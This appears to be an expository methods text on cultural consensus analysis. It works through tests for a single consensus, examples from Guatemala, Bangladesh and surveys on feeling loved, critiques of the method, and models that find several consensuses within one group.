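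The analysis gives each unknown a posterior distribution, which is a range of values with probabilities attached. Its mean or median serves as the estimate. The middle 95% is a 95% credible interval, which has a .95 probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right. In the science survey, the estimated average ability was −.61, with an interval from −1.57 to .36. Converted into probabilities, these figures give an average person a 35% chance of knowing the answer to an average question, with a plausible range of 17% to 59%.

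For a yes-or-no question, the posterior for the group's answer is just a probability, p, that the answer is yes. Researchers often report its standard deviation instead:

√(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation is 0 when the model gives one answer a probability of 1, and .5 when it gives yes and no equal probability. A standard deviation of .42 means that one answer has a probability of about .77 and the other about .23.

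All of this holds only if the group has one set of answers, and the model can report very little uncertainty even when that is doubtful. Oravecz and colleagues also applied their model to a quiz about ageing that 1,167 Americans answered in 1994. On the statement that older workers have fewer accidents, 566 people said true, 408 said false and 193 said they didn't know. The model gave "false" as the consensus, with practically no uncertainty. Oravecz and colleagues explain that the consensus on such items probably comes mainly from the most knowledgeable people, meaning those whose answers were closest to the consensus on the other items.

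The gerontologists' answer key marks the statement about accidents as true. A different answer from the model is not necessarily an error, since the model estimates what the public believes, and the consensus differed from the experts on at least nine of the 25 items. For example, the consensus was that old people are lonely, which the experts deny. But 58% of those who gave an opinion about accidents said the statement was true, so it is hard to see in what sense the public believed it was false.

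The same could happen with a question about a daughter's duties. A researcher therefore needs to report the raw split next to the consensus answer and test whether a single set of answers fits the data. One way to test this is to compare the real answers with answers simulated from the fitted model.

### What Americans think makes people feel loved

People's ideas about feeling loved come close to being shared expectations of how to treat one another, though feeling loved is not exactly a value. In *What does it mean to feel loved*, Heshmati, Oravecz and colleagues (2019) asked 495 American adults whether most people would feel loved in each of 60 situations. Some situations were pleasant, such as a greeting from a pet, some were neutral, such as feeling close to nature, and some were unpleasant, such as someone acting possessive.

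The answers converged on a consensus that included both romantic and nonromantic situations. According to *Love actually*, Penn State's press release about the study, small nonromantic gestures, such as someone showing compassion or a child snuggling up, ranked highest, and controlling behaviour ranked near the bottom. More people agreed about the snuggling child than about someone saying "I love you". Respondents split almost evenly over positive feedback on the internet. Men tended to know the consensus less well, while people in relationships and those with agreeable or neurotic personalities tended to know it better.

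In an earlier survey, *Do People Agree on What Makes One Feel Loved?*, Oravecz, Muth and Vandekerckhove (2016) collected situations that might make someone feel loved from the public and the research literature, then asked 150 people on an online marketplace for small tasks about 53 of them. Each item began "Most people feel loved when", and respondents could answer true, false or don't know. Of those who answered true or false, 97% said that most people feel loved when someone cares for them.

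Two items on which people were almost evenly divided came out very differently. Attending a religious ceremony got 51% true, and the model gave "true" as the consensus with a standard deviation of .02, or near certainty. Feeling close to nature got 46% true, and the model gave "false" with a standard deviation of .49, which is a probability of only about .60. The likely reason is that people who knew the consensus on other items tended to say true about the ceremony, while their answers about nature had no such pattern. (The published table also gives standard deviations of .34 and .46 for two items that about 95% of people endorsed, although the text calls them virtually certain. One or the other must be wrong, so the uncertainty figures need some caution.)

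In the 2016 survey, 44% of those who chose true or false said that most people feel loved when someone wants to know where they are at all times. The model still gave "false" as the consensus, with a standard deviation of .03. The press release quotes Heshmati as saying that Americans don't find this behaviour loving. The larger sample may have agreed more closely, but the earlier figures suggest that the public was divided.

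Agreement across the whole list also needs a comparison. Mixing snuggling with possessiveness makes it easy for people to agree, just as adding cruelty to a list of duties would. Heshmati suggests that more communal societies may see controlling behaviour as affection, which only a study elsewhere could test. Heshmati, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Consensus on Everyday Experiences of Feeling Loved*, have since studied the topic in Spain, where they did fieldwork with 50 people before finalising the questionnaire. This is better than translating the American list because it can reveal situations that Americans wouldn't think of.

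The study used only community-view questions, so respondents described when they believed most people feel loved, not when they did themselves, as the psychologist and journalist Christian Jarrett pointed out in a digest of the research. The consensus could therefore be a shared mistake, like the Riyadh men's beliefs about one another. *I feel loved when other people feel loved*, a follow-up with 495 participants, made the comparison needed to check this, setting people's answers about themselves against their answers about others and against the consensus.

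Other researchers have used the consensus as if it described personal experience. *How much we express love predicts how much we feel loved* (2025) reports a study in which people repeatedly rated how loved they felt at that moment, from 0 to 100. The paper cites the earlier findings as grounds for thinking that participants' answers largely matched the cultural consensus. But agreement about what makes most people feel loved can't show what any participant was responding to when they chose a rating. It also can't show that one person's 70 means more love than another's 50, since the two may use the scale differently.

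## Judging whether the answers show one consensus

Consensus analysis produces a set of answers from any completed questionnaires, whether or not the respondents share anything. Before trusting those answers, the researcher has to check that one pattern of agreement can explain who agreed with whom, because the formal model cannot represent a second sizeable pattern.

Researchers customarily look at three results:

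- The eigenvalue ratio, which should be at least 3 to 1. A lower ratio means that a second pattern of agreement is not much smaller than the first.
- The loadings, none of which should be negative. Someone with a negative loading tends to say yes where the others say no.
- The average competence, which should be about .5 or more. Weller's guide to the method calls an average of about .66 a strong pattern.

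An eigenvalue is the sum of everyone's squared loadings on a factor. If 24 people all load at .8 on the first factor, its eigenvalue is 24 × .8², or about 15.4, and it accounts for 64% of the variation in their answers. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second doesn't show whether either is large. A small first eigenvalue can still be three times the second, so the researcher also needs the average competence. Even with an average of .66, two people's answers typically correlate at only about .44.

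These cut-offs are conventions that don't follow from the theory. Romney and colleagues required only that the first factor be all positive and have "several times" the variance of the second, and that the factors after it be small and decline slowly. Chance alone can produce a negative loading. On 20 yes-or-no questions, someone with a true competence of .1 would get a competence estimate below zero about one time in four, even when scored against the true answers. Researchers have also applied the cut-offs loosely. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger, 1999) lists several studies that claimed a consensus with an average competence below .54, one of them with ratios of only about 2.5 to 1.

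### A pass and a failure in one Guatemalan town

Weller's research on beliefs about illness, in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people, produced both a clear pass and a clear failure of the test for consensus. *A review of consensus analysis methods in consumer culture, organizational culture* (Horowitz, 2009) reports that 20 women named and described all the illnesses they could think of, which gave a list of 27. Informants then sorted the illnesses by whether they are contagious and by whether they need a hot or a cold remedy. The hot-cold distinction comes from an old medical theory, descended from Hippocrates, in which foods, illnesses and medicines have hot or cold qualities.

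| | Contagion | Hot and cold remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variation explained by the first four factors | .69, .08, .05, .03 | .23, .20, .10, .10 |
| Ratio of the first factor to the second | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Negative loadings on the first factor | none | 11 |
| Average correlation between two informants | .69 | .13 |

The answers about contagion pass every test, with an average competence of .82. All 24 people said that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were contagious and that six other diseases, including arthritis and diabetes, were not. The answers about remedies fail every test. To check whether the town might contain two separate cultures on this subject, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 people with positive loadings by themselves. The first two factors were again almost equal, at .24 and .22, and some loadings were again negative. Romney and colleagues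 concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicines.

This is good evidence that the tests can detect a missing consensus. The list of diseases and the kind of task were the same both times, so unfamiliar diseases or a confusing format can't easily explain the failure. The result was also unexpected, because many writers had assumed that beliefs about hot and cold were shared across Latin America.

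The town had no consensus on the list as a whole, but most people may well have shared a few of the beliefs on it. On remedies, 20 of the 23 informants agreed about rheumatism, and 20 agreed about allergies. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, that much agreement on a given disease would occur about once in 2,000 times.

### When one question splits the town

A pass also applies only to the list of questions as a whole. Suppose 200 townspeople answer 30 questions about children's duties, each person has a competence of .7, and the answers pass all the usual tests. The townspeople could still split on whether a daughter should give up her job to nurse her father, with 110 saying yes and 90 saying no.

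Someone with a competence of .7 has an .85 chance of giving the group's answer, and so is .85/.15, or 5.67, times as likely to be right as wrong. Yes has 20 more votes than no. The logarithm of the odds in favour of yes is therefore

20 × ln(5.67) = 34.7

which is odds of more than a thousand trillion to one. The posterior probability that the group's answer is yes is practically 1.

But if the group's answer is yes, the same model predicts that about 170 of the 200 people will say yes, with a standard error of 5. The actual number is 110, about 12 standard errors below the prediction.

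The model can give a probability near 1 to an answer that fits so badly because it allows only two possibilities, yes and no, and leaves out the possibility that the town has no single answer. The yes votes are 60 short of the number expected if the group's answer is yes, and the no votes are 80 short of the number expected if it is no. Both shortfalls are practically impossible, but the second is even less likely, and the posterior depends only on how their likelihoods compare.

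| Split among 200 people | Odds in favour of the majority answer | Standard errors below the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 170 to 30 | about 10¹⁰⁵ to 1 | 0 |
| 140 to 60 | about 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 6 |
| 110 to 90 | about 10¹⁵ to 1 | 12 |
| 101 to 99 | 32 to 1 | 14 |

Even a majority of two gives a posterior probability of .97.

The customary tests would hardly register the split over the daughter's job. When 85% of people agree on a question, the average corrected agreement between two of them is (2 × .85 − 1)², or .49. When 55% agree, it is .01. With one split question among 30, the average over the whole questionnaire falls only to .47, and the estimated competence falls from .70 to .69. If ten of the 30 questions split 110 to 90, the estimated competence would still be about .57. The eigenvalue ratio would hold up too, as long as different people were in the minority each time. (If the same 90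 people dissented on all ten questions, they would create a second pattern of agreement.)

In the Guatemalan answers about contagion, 14 people said that tonsillitis was contagious and 10 said that it wasn't, yet the model classified every disease with a probability above .9999. An average competence of .82 implies that about 22 of the 24 people should give the group's answer. If they all had that competence, a majority as small as 14 would occur about once in 50,000 times. Romney and colleagues were right to warn against relying on the answer to any single question, but their probability for tonsillitis doesn't reflect how unexpected this split was.

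For every question, a researcher should therefore report three figures alongside the posterior probability: the percentage of people who gave the majority answer, the percentage the model predicts, and the gap between them in standard errors. In a large survey, a trivial gap can look serious when measured in standard errors. With 2,000 respondents, 83% is 2.5 standard errors below a prediction of 85%, but nobody would call the town divided. The researcher should decide whether the town shares the view mainly by looking at the percentage who gave the majority answer.

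A model that estimates the difficulty of each question would fit the answers about the daughter's job much better, because it would rate that question as hard. Its result would also be less certain. If it set the difficulty so that 55% was the expected share, the odds in favour of yes would fall to (.55/.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. Even with the better fit, the town would still be divided, since 90 of the 200 people said no.

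### How well the consensus predicts what people say

Eigenvalues are hard to interpret, and a ratio of 4 to 1 means little to someone who wants to know how far a town agrees. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, proposed judging the model by its predictions. Their method checks how well the estimated answers and competence scores predict what each person said, compared with guessing. The general formula for a measure of this kind is

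proportional reduction in error = (errors from guessing − errors from the model) / errors from guessing

Guessing is wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions. If the consensus answers match 85% of what people said, they are wrong 15% of the time, and the reduction in error is (.50 − .15)/.50, or .7. For the question that split 110 to 90, the consensus answer is wrong 45% of the time, so the reduction is only .1. The measure can therefore show that the consensus describes one item badly even when it describes the whole list well.

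Romney and colleagues published how many people gave each answer about each disease, so a rough version of this calculation is possible for Guatemala. It predicts the majority answer for everyone and ignores differences in competence. On contagion, the majority answers match 90% of the 648 individual answers, a reduction in error of about .8. On remedies, they match about 65%, a reduction of about .3.

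The second figure, 65%, overstates the agreement because the majority answers come from the same responses they are used to predict. They would do better than guessing even if people shared no beliefs. If 23 people answered by tossing coins, the majority answer for each disease would still match 58% of their answers on average, so the 65% should be compared with 58%. The gap is small but too large to be luck, since with 27 diseases the coin-toss figure would rarely be more than two or three points from 58%.

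### Comparing the answers with random ones

Researchers can make the same comparison for eigenvalues, by simulating random answers from the same number of people to the same number of questions and running the analysis on them many times. The mathematics of random matrices gives a rough idea of the result. If N people answer M yes-or-no questions at random, the largest factor accounts for about

(1 + √(N/M))² / N

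of the variation. For 23 people and 27 diseases, that is .16. The first two factors in the answers about remedies were .23 and .20, so both were larger than chance would explain. For 12 people the formula gives .23, and the first factor in the subset was .24, which is about what random answers would produce.

These comparisons fit the conclusion that the town had no single set of answers about remedies. They also suggest that the informants weren't just guessing, and that the analysis of the 12 people missed whatever pattern there was. Romney and colleagues report no separate analysis of the other 11. Mueller and Veinott, in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, have since reanalysed Weller's data on beliefs with a model that can find several groups that disagree.

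For the Irvine students who took the general-knowledge test, the first eigenvalue was 13.95, and the next four were 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. After allowing for what the students knew, the same mathematics implies that chance would produce a second eigenvalue of up to about 2.8. One set of answers therefore seems enough to explain who agreed with whom.

Comparing the answers with coin tosses is too weak a test when people tend to say yes. Suppose everyone in a town says yes to 90% of the questions and no to the other 10%, which each person picks at random. Two people will match on 82% of the questions (.9² + .1²), and the correction for guessing turns this into .64. Everyone will seem to have a competence of .8, and the answers will pass all the customary tests, although the townspeople share only a habit of saying yes. To detect this, the researcher can shuffle each person's answers among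 the questions, which keeps the number of yeses but destroys any agreement about particular duties. If the shuffled answers pass as easily as the real ones, passing is not evidence of shared views.

Romney and colleagues suggest another check for the same problem, using covariance, which measures whether two people's answers vary together. A tendency to say yes doesn't affect it. If an analysis based on matching answers finds a strong consensus but one based on covariance doesn't, the apparent consensus may come from that tendency.

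### Simulating answers from the fitted model

Random answers show what the data would look like if nobody shared anything, while a posterior predictive check shows what the data would look like if the model were right. The researcher draws a plausible set of competences and consensus answers from the fitted model, uses them to simulate a full set of responses, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. She then checks whether the real responses look like the simulated ones.

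The check can reveal a problem only in the statistics she compares. If she compares only the eigenvalues, she may miss a single split question, for the same reason that it hardly affects the usual tests. If she compares the share of people who gave each answer, the 110 to 90 split will stand out, because almost none of the simulated towns will have a majority that small.

A rough check of this kind is possible by hand for the answers about contagion. With a competence of .82, each person has a .91 chance of giving the group's answer, so all 24 people should agree on a given disease about 10% of the time (.91²⁴). The model therefore predicts unanimous answers on about three of the 27 diseases, but there were nine, along with more close splits than predicted. Some diseases were clearly much easier to classify than others, although the model assumes that all the questions are equally difficult.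 The consensus on measles is therefore even more secure than the average competence suggests, and the consensus on tonsillitis is much less secure.

A predictive check can also be too lenient, because the researcher fits the model to the same answers she tests it against. She can make the test stricter by estimating the consensus from half of the respondents and using it to predict the other half's answers.

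### When a simple index of agreement is enough

If the claim concerns only one value, the researcher may not need consensus analysis at all. Conway and Schaller (1998), in *Methods for the Measurement of Consensual Beliefs Within Groups*, review several ways of measuring consensus on a single belief, including the percentage who agree and how widely the answers are spread. One index based on spread is rWG, which organisational psychologists use to decide whether the members of a team agree closely enough for an average of their ratings to describe the team. It compares the variance of the ratings, s², with the variance that would result if people chose every step of the scale equally often:

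rWG = 1 − s² / ((A² − 1)/12)

where A is the number of steps. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random ratings give about 0. Researchers often require at least .7.

The rWG index and the correlation between people's ratings can give opposite results. Ana, Ben and Carla have the same priorities, and their ratings of the five duties correlated at 1. But they don't hold the values equally strongly, and they gave the duty to nurse a sick parent 10, 3 and 9. Those ratings have a variance of 14.3, compared with 8.25 for random ratings on a ten-step scale, so their rWG is below zero, which researchers usually report as 0. If everyone in a town instead rates every duty 6 or 7 out of 7, choosing at random, they all hold the values. Their ratings have a variance of .25, compared with 4 for random ratings across the whole scale, so rWG is .94. But the townspeople have no shared priorities, and the ratings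 of any two of them correlate at about zero.

For a yes-or-no question on which a share p of the people agree, rWG equals (2p − 1)², which is also the average corrected agreement between pairs of people on that question. Consensus analysis uses the same information plus the record of who agreed with whom. The researcher needs that record to find out whether the same people keep dissenting, but not to find out whether the town is divided over the daughter's job.

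The rWG index can overstate agreement because people rarely use a whole rating scale evenly, even when they have no shared view. If everyone avoids the lower half out of politeness, the index will be high however little they agree. As with the eigenvalues, the result depends on what the researcher assumes random answers look like.

### Whether the method assumes what it finds

Aunger's more fundamental objection was that the method assumes an idealist view of culture, in which a culture is a body of ideas that exists independently of the people who hold them. The analysis counts each person's departures from the group's answers as a lack of competence. Since it also defines culture as what people share, it will almost inevitably describe agreement as culture. Aunger preferred a realist definition, in which a belief is cultural if people learned it from others, even if few of them hold it.

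He tested the method on interviews with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. He drew many subsamples, including one that left out the youngest people, and varied which questions he included and how he coded the answers. These changes produced significantly different consensus answers. Random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group differed from one another almost as much as samples from different groups did. He could also fairly easily construct a subsample that failed the tests for consensus, although all his other analyses indicated one. A person's competence score depended on who else was in the sample, and people with high scores were not more intelligent, better educated or more central in their social networks.

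The article only summarises these results, so readers can't tell how many of the consensus answers changed or whether the changes involved foods that most people agreed about. Aunger admitted that he had broken some unwritten rules of the method by constructing samples, recoding answers as missing and coding the same data in several ways. He argued that fieldworkers have to make such choices anyway. This is a reasonable defence of varying the sample, but it is less convincing for the subsample that failed, because someone who tries enough subsamples will probably find one that fails by chance.

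Some instability is also to be expected where opinion is nearly evenly divided. If 58% of the Guatemalan town thought that tonsillitis was contagious, as in the sample, about one in seven random samples of 24 people would have a majority for the opposite answer. The analysis would then report that answer as the consensus and still assign it a high probability. Aunger's results may therefore be less damaging to the method when it is used to describe topics on which people agree strongly, but they are a serious problem for anyone who reports every consensus answer with equal confidence.

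Aunger also cited published studies in which agreement didn't show whether a belief was cultural. People in Guatemala and elsewhere almost certainly learned about hot and cold remedies from one another, since nobody would reinvent Hippocrates' theory alone, yet they didn't agree about them. Americans have no such theory, but when Boster and Weller asked Americans to classify foods as hot or cold, their answers were as consistent as those of people who had grown up with one. The Americans seem to have relied on each food's spiciness and serving temperature. An analyst who knew nothing about the United States would have concluded that Americans had a traditional system of hot and cold foods.

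People who agree with the group often look like experts in other ways, but this does not prove that their agreement reflects knowledge. Aunger cites D'Andrade's observation about word-association tests, where people say the first word that comes to mind. Those who give the usual answers tend to have the other characteristics of experts, even though there is nothing to know in such a test.

Romney replied in the same year. Horowitz reports that the reply discussed Weller's Guatemalan research at length and defended consensus analysis as a statistical model. Romney claimed that "precise, testable, and replicable knowledge" was impossible without systematic data collection and the consensus model. He also showed that informants' competence was significantly related to how many children they had. Horowitz doesn't try to settle the dispute, but takes it as a reminder that the method measures only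 one part of a culture, its shared knowledge.

The finding about children is good evidence against the suggestion that competence scores mean nothing outside the analysis, because the number of children someone has isn't used to calculate the score. The broader claim doesn't answer Aunger's doubt that the results were replicable, because a researcher who uses the same statistical model on different samples from one population can still get different answers.

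The method assumes a single set of answers, but the data can contradict that assumption, as they did in the case of hot and cold remedies. The charge that the method confirms its own assumptions is therefore too strong. Aunger is right, though, that a pass shows only that people agree, not why they agree, and the reasons matter a great deal for values. He quotes the anthropologist Roger Keesing's warning that people may share a value, at least outwardly, even though it serves some of them at the expense of others. If the whole town says that a daughter should give up her job to nurse her father, the analysis can't show whether everyone believes this or the daughters don't dare to question it.

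Unstable answers are easier to deal with. The researcher can split her respondents at random into two halves, analyse each half separately, and repeat this many times. Some duties will have the same consensus answer every time. If the answer about the daughter's job keeps switching between yes and no, the researcher shouldn't report a consensus on it, whatever odds the full sample gives.

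## Finding several consensuses inside one group

If the answer about the daughter's job keeps switching between yes and no, the townspeople may disagree only on that question. But the same people may also side together on several questions, in which case the town has two consensuses. Such a town can still pass the usual tests for a single consensus.

### How two camps can pass as one group

The 1986 matching equation is enough to show how this happens, although Romney and colleagues did not make the calculation below. Suppose a town has two camps of equal size that give opposite answers to a share q of the yes-or-no questions and the same answers to the rest. Each person knows their own camp's answer to a question with probability D, their competence, and otherwise guesses.

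Two people from the same camp then have an expected agreement, corrected for guessing, of D². Two people from different camps also have D² on the undisputed questions. On a disputed question they can match only if at least one of them guesses, which makes the corrected figure −D². Over the whole list, their agreement is

(1 − q)D² − qD² = (1 − 2q)D²

The table of agreement between all N people therefore has four blocks:

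| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A | D² | (1 − 2q)D² |
| Camp B | (1 − 2q)D² | D² |

A factor analysis of this table finds two patterns. In one, everybody has the same loading, and the eigenvalue is the sum of a row:

(N/2)D² + (N/2)(1 − 2q)D² = ND²(1 − q)

In the other, the two camps have equal loadings with opposite signs, and the eigenvalue is the difference between the two halves of a row:

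(N/2)D² − (N/2)(1 − 2q)D² = ND²q

The eigenvalue ratio is therefore (1 − q)/q. Camps that contradict each other on a quarter of the questions reach exactly 3 to 1, the customary minimum, and everyone's loading on the first factor is positive. With a competence of .8, the figures are:

| Share of questions in dispute | Eigenvalue ratio | Everyone's first loading | Second loadings of the two camps |
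|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | .76 | .25 and −.25 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | .72 | .36 and −.36 |
| 25% | 3 to 1 | .69 | .40 and −.40 |
| 33% | 2 to 1 | .65 | .46 and −.46 |

These are expected values. In real data, sampling noise tends to increase the smaller eigenvalue by a larger proportion, so camps opposed on a quarter of the questions would often have a ratio just below 3 to 1. Camps opposed on a fifth of the questions should usually pass the test.

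The researcher would then report one consensus, and its answer to each disputed question would depend on luck. In a sample of 200 people, chance typically gives one side of such a question a lead of about eight votes. With loadings of .69, the formal model converts that lead into odds of about 850,000 to 1 in favor of that side's answer.

The first factor represents a smaller camp less well. Suppose that 20% of the town contradicts the other 80% on half of the questions. The agreement between a member of the minority and a member of the majority is then (1 − 2 × .5)D², or zero. The majority's eigenvalue is .8ND² and the minority's is .2ND², a ratio of 4 to 1. The majority's loadings on the first factor are all D and the minority's expected loading is zero, so the factor describes only the majority.

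The model therefore treats the dissenters as if they were guessing at random and gives their answers no weight, though they may know their own camp's answers well. If everyone's competence is .8, the average loading for the town is still .64, close to what Weller's guide calls a strong pattern. About half of the minority would have loadings slightly below zero by chance, which should warn a researcher who requires that no loadings be negative. But if the minority disputes 40% of the questions instead of half, its expected loading rises to .21 and the ratio to 4.3, so there may be no negative loadings to warn the researcher.

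When two equal camps disagree on more than half of the questions, the pattern that divides them becomes larger than the pattern they share. Mueller and Veinott found an extreme case in the US Senate. They analysed 19 votes from 2005 and 2006 that the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, had identified as important to its members. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, but more than half of the senators had negative loadings. Someone looking only at the ratio would have concluded that the Senate had an unusually strong consensus on labour issues.

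### Looking for the second camp

The easiest remedy is to plot each person's second loading against their first. In the town split over a quarter of the questions, the plot would show one cluster at (.69, .40) and another at (.69, −.40). In the town with the 20% minority, the majority would be at (.8, 0), the minority at (0, .8), and anyone who was guessing near (0, 0). Because dissenters agree with one another and people who guess agree with nobody, the plot can separate dissent from ignorance, which the first loadings alone can't do.

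If the researcher already suspects which people might differ, she can compare agreement within and between those groups. Higher agreement within one group doesn't show that the groups have different consensuses, because well-informed people agree more with one another even when everyone shares one set of answers. Anders and colleagues proved a result for continuous answers that gives a better comparison. The correlation between two people's answers is the product of three correlations: each person's with their own group's consensus, and the one between the two groups' consensuses. If the groups share a consensus, the third correlation is 1, so only the first two affect the product.

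The same reasoning works for yes-or-no answers corrected for guessing. Suppose that people who have nursed a parent agree with one another at .49, and people who haven't agree at .36. Their typical competences are then .7 and .6, so with a single consensus the agreement between the groups should be .42. If it is only .21, the two groups' consensus answers correlate at .5, so they differ on about a quarter of the questions.

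The researcher can then analyse each group separately and compare their answers question by question. This comparison is needed because both groups would also pass the tests if they gave the same answers. Each group also needs enough people to establish its answers, which means about 23 people at a competence of .5. To include 23 people from a 20% minority, a random sample would need about 115 people.

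### Two accounts of bleeding after childbirth

Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, studied what women and those who care for them in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, believe about the signs, causes and treatment of heavy bleeding after birth. They found two cultural models, one associated with traditional birth attendants and the other with professionally trained ones, a difference that a single set of answers can hide.

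A companion paper, *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* (Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues, 2009), describes interviews with 98 lay women, 37 traditional attendants and 14 professionals, such as doctors, nurses and midwives. Each person answered 234 yes-or-no questions. The researchers based the questions on terms that at least 20% of the non-professionals had mentioned in earlier interviews, and added medical terms that the professionals used consistently. Without the added terms, the questionnaire could have left out the subjects on which the groups disagreed.

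Sibley and colleagues first fitted the formal model to the 135 people who were not professionals. This group passed, with a ratio of 5.5 (the abstract gives 5.9), no negative loadings and an average competence of .59. The researchers then compared all three groups. On average, pairs of professionals gave the same answer to 78% of the questions, pairs of traditional attendants to 69%, and unrelated pairs to 67%.

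An ordinary significance test would be misleading here, because 149 people form 11,026 pairs and each person belongs to 148 of them. Sibley and colleagues used the quadratic assignment procedure, which shuffles people's identities many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Both groups agreed more among themselves than chance would explain.

The comparison of individual questions was more informative. Even with a strict correction for making hundreds of comparisons, the professionals differed from the traditional attendants on 15 questions and from the lay women on 20. The traditional attendants and the lay women did not differ significantly on any. These are some of the largest differences, as percentages answering yes:

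| Question | Professionals | Traditional attendants | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do malevolent spirits cause excessive bleeding? | 0 | 78 | 84 |
| Does a retained placenta cause excessive bleeding? | 100 | 30 | 45 |
| Are women with many children at greater risk? | 100 | 32 | 14 |
| Is bleeding to cleanse the womb of old blood necessary for health? | 29 | 95 | 92 |

If the researchers had pooled everyone's answers and taken the majority, they would have reported that spirits cause excessive bleeding (about 75% said yes) and that a retained placenta does not (about 46% said yes). They would have missed the professionals' unanimous and medically important answer.

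The usual tests would probably not have shown that the professionals differed. Twenty questions are about 9% of the list, so even with equal numbers of professionals and lay women, the expected eigenvalue ratio would be about 10 to 1. The professionals' scores would have looked normal too. They agreed with one another on 78% of the questions, which implies a competence of about .75 relative to their own consensus. Opposing the others on 9% of the list reduces their loading to about .62, still slightly above the average for everyone else. These calculations are rough, because the groups were not exact opposites on those questions and a sample of 14 professionals can reveal only large differences.

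The women's own accounts suggest that their differing beliefs about spirits mattered less in practice than in the questionnaire. Sibley and colleagues collected 18 detailed accounts of births with heavy bleeding. Only one mentioned spirits as a cause, and in only two did the family seek spiritual treatment. The belief that bleeding is normal and cleansing mattered more, since in several cases it delayed the decision to get help.

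### Letting the answers sort people into groups

Dividing people by occupation works only if the researcher thinks of occupation. In 2012, Anders and Batchelder extended the formal model so that it could find the groups from the answers alone. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) did the same for rating scales. The model for continuous answers by Anders and colleagues also allows several consensuses. It assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group and answers based on that group's consensus, but that people differ in their competence and habits of answering.

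A researcher using that model has to choose the number of groups before fitting it. She can make a first guess from the eigenvalues, since a sample drawn from three groups should have three large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop. She can then fit the model with different numbers of groups and check which version reproduces the structure of the real answers.

Mueller and Veinott automated the choice of how many groups to use. Their program assigns people to groups at random, works out each group's most likely answers, and moves everyone to the group that fits them best. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The program does this for different numbers of groups and picks the number with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which improves as the model fits the data better and worsens with each additional quantity the model has to estimate.

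For the Senate, the BIC favoured four groups. Two contained only Republicans, one contained only Democrats, and the fourth contained 14 Democrats, an independent and one Republican. The program had no information about party membership, so this is good evidence that the method can find real groups.

Mueller and Veinott also reanalysed the Guatemalan answers about hot and cold remedies, in which Romney and colleagues had found no coherent shared beliefs. The model with the best BIC had two groups, which agreed about 13 of the 27 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. On the disputed diseases, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for the rest, and the other group did the reverse. For the answers about contagion, the model with the best BIC had a single group.

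The two-camp calculation supports this result. Equal camps opposed on 14 of 27 questions should produce two eigenvalues of nearly the same size and negative loadings for about half of the people. Romney and colleagues found both. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the first factor can be almost any mixture of the two patterns, so positive and negative loadings on it need not correspond to the two camps. For this reason, their separate analysis of the people with positive loadings may have failed to isolate one camp.

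The sample is still very small, and Mueller and Veinott chose the 14 disputed diseases after seeing how the groups answered. That choice made it almost inevitable that any relationship in one group would be reversed in the other. It did not guarantee a relationship with contagion, however, because the program had not used the contagion answers to form the groups. The correlations were strong, at .79 and −.85, and group membership was also related to age and number of children. The women may therefore have had two opposing theories about remedies, but a second sample would have to confirm this.

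### Predicting a group's view of something nobody asked about

All of these models treat each consensus as a list of separate answers. If nobody asked whether a son should pay for his mother's dentist, the models can't infer the answer, even from answers about her rent and medicine. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) addressed this with a model that also estimates the number of consensuses.

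The model needs people's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and an embedding for each item. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network has learned to use for a word, a sentence or an image, so that similar things have similar numbers. Gürkan and Suchow used embeddings of 300 numbers for foods, hazards and famous people, 768 for jokes and 512 for pictures of faces. The model then has three main parts:

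- Each group has its own set of weights. Multiplying an item's numbers by a group's weights and adding up the results gives that group's consensus position on the item, including items that nobody rated.
- Each person belongs to one group. Their ratings depart from its consensus because of personal error, item difficulty and their own shift and stretch of the scale, as in the continuous model of Anders and colleagues.
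- A Dirichlet process, which is a prior distribution over ways of dividing people up, allows any number of groups. It works like breaking a stick. A random fraction of the stick is the first group's share of the population, a random fraction of what remains is the second group's share, and so on. The ratings determine how many groups end up with members, although Gürkan and Suchow set an upper limit to keep the computation manageable.

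Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, which covered the effectiveness of leaders, the funniness of jokes, the healthiness of foods, the riskiness of activities and technologies, and first impressions of faces. They usually fitted the model to about 80% of the items and predicted the ratings of the rest. A standard consensus model explained almost none of the variation in ratings of new items. With embeddings and a single consensus, the model explained 33% on average, and with several consensuses it explained 41%. The typical error fell from .22 to .20 on the scale from 0 to 1. When they shuffled the embeddings among the leaders, the model explained nothing, so its predictions depended on what the embeddings represented.

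Allowing several consensuses therefore helped somewhat, but it is less clear that the groups were subcultures. The model found more than one consensus in all 40 sets, with an average of 4.8 per set. It found five about the hair colour of the people in the pictures and seven about whether they had long hair. People may disagree about what counts as long hair, but it seems unlikely that seven subcultures each have their own view of it.

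Many of these groups were also tiny, since even one member counted as a group. Gürkan and Suchow therefore reported the entropy of the memberships, which is low when nearly everyone is in one group. The average was 1.39, which is between the values for two and three groups of equal size. For ratings of age, the entropy was .03, so the second "culture" must have contained well under 1% of the raters.

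The number of groups also depended heavily on how the model handled habits of answering. Gürkan and Suchow removed one part of the model at a time for the ratings of leaders:

| Version of the model | Variation explained | Consensuses found |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 35% | 6 |
| Same stretch for everyone | 31% | 1 |
| Same shift for everyone | 25% | 2 |
| Same difficulty for every item | 24% | 8 |
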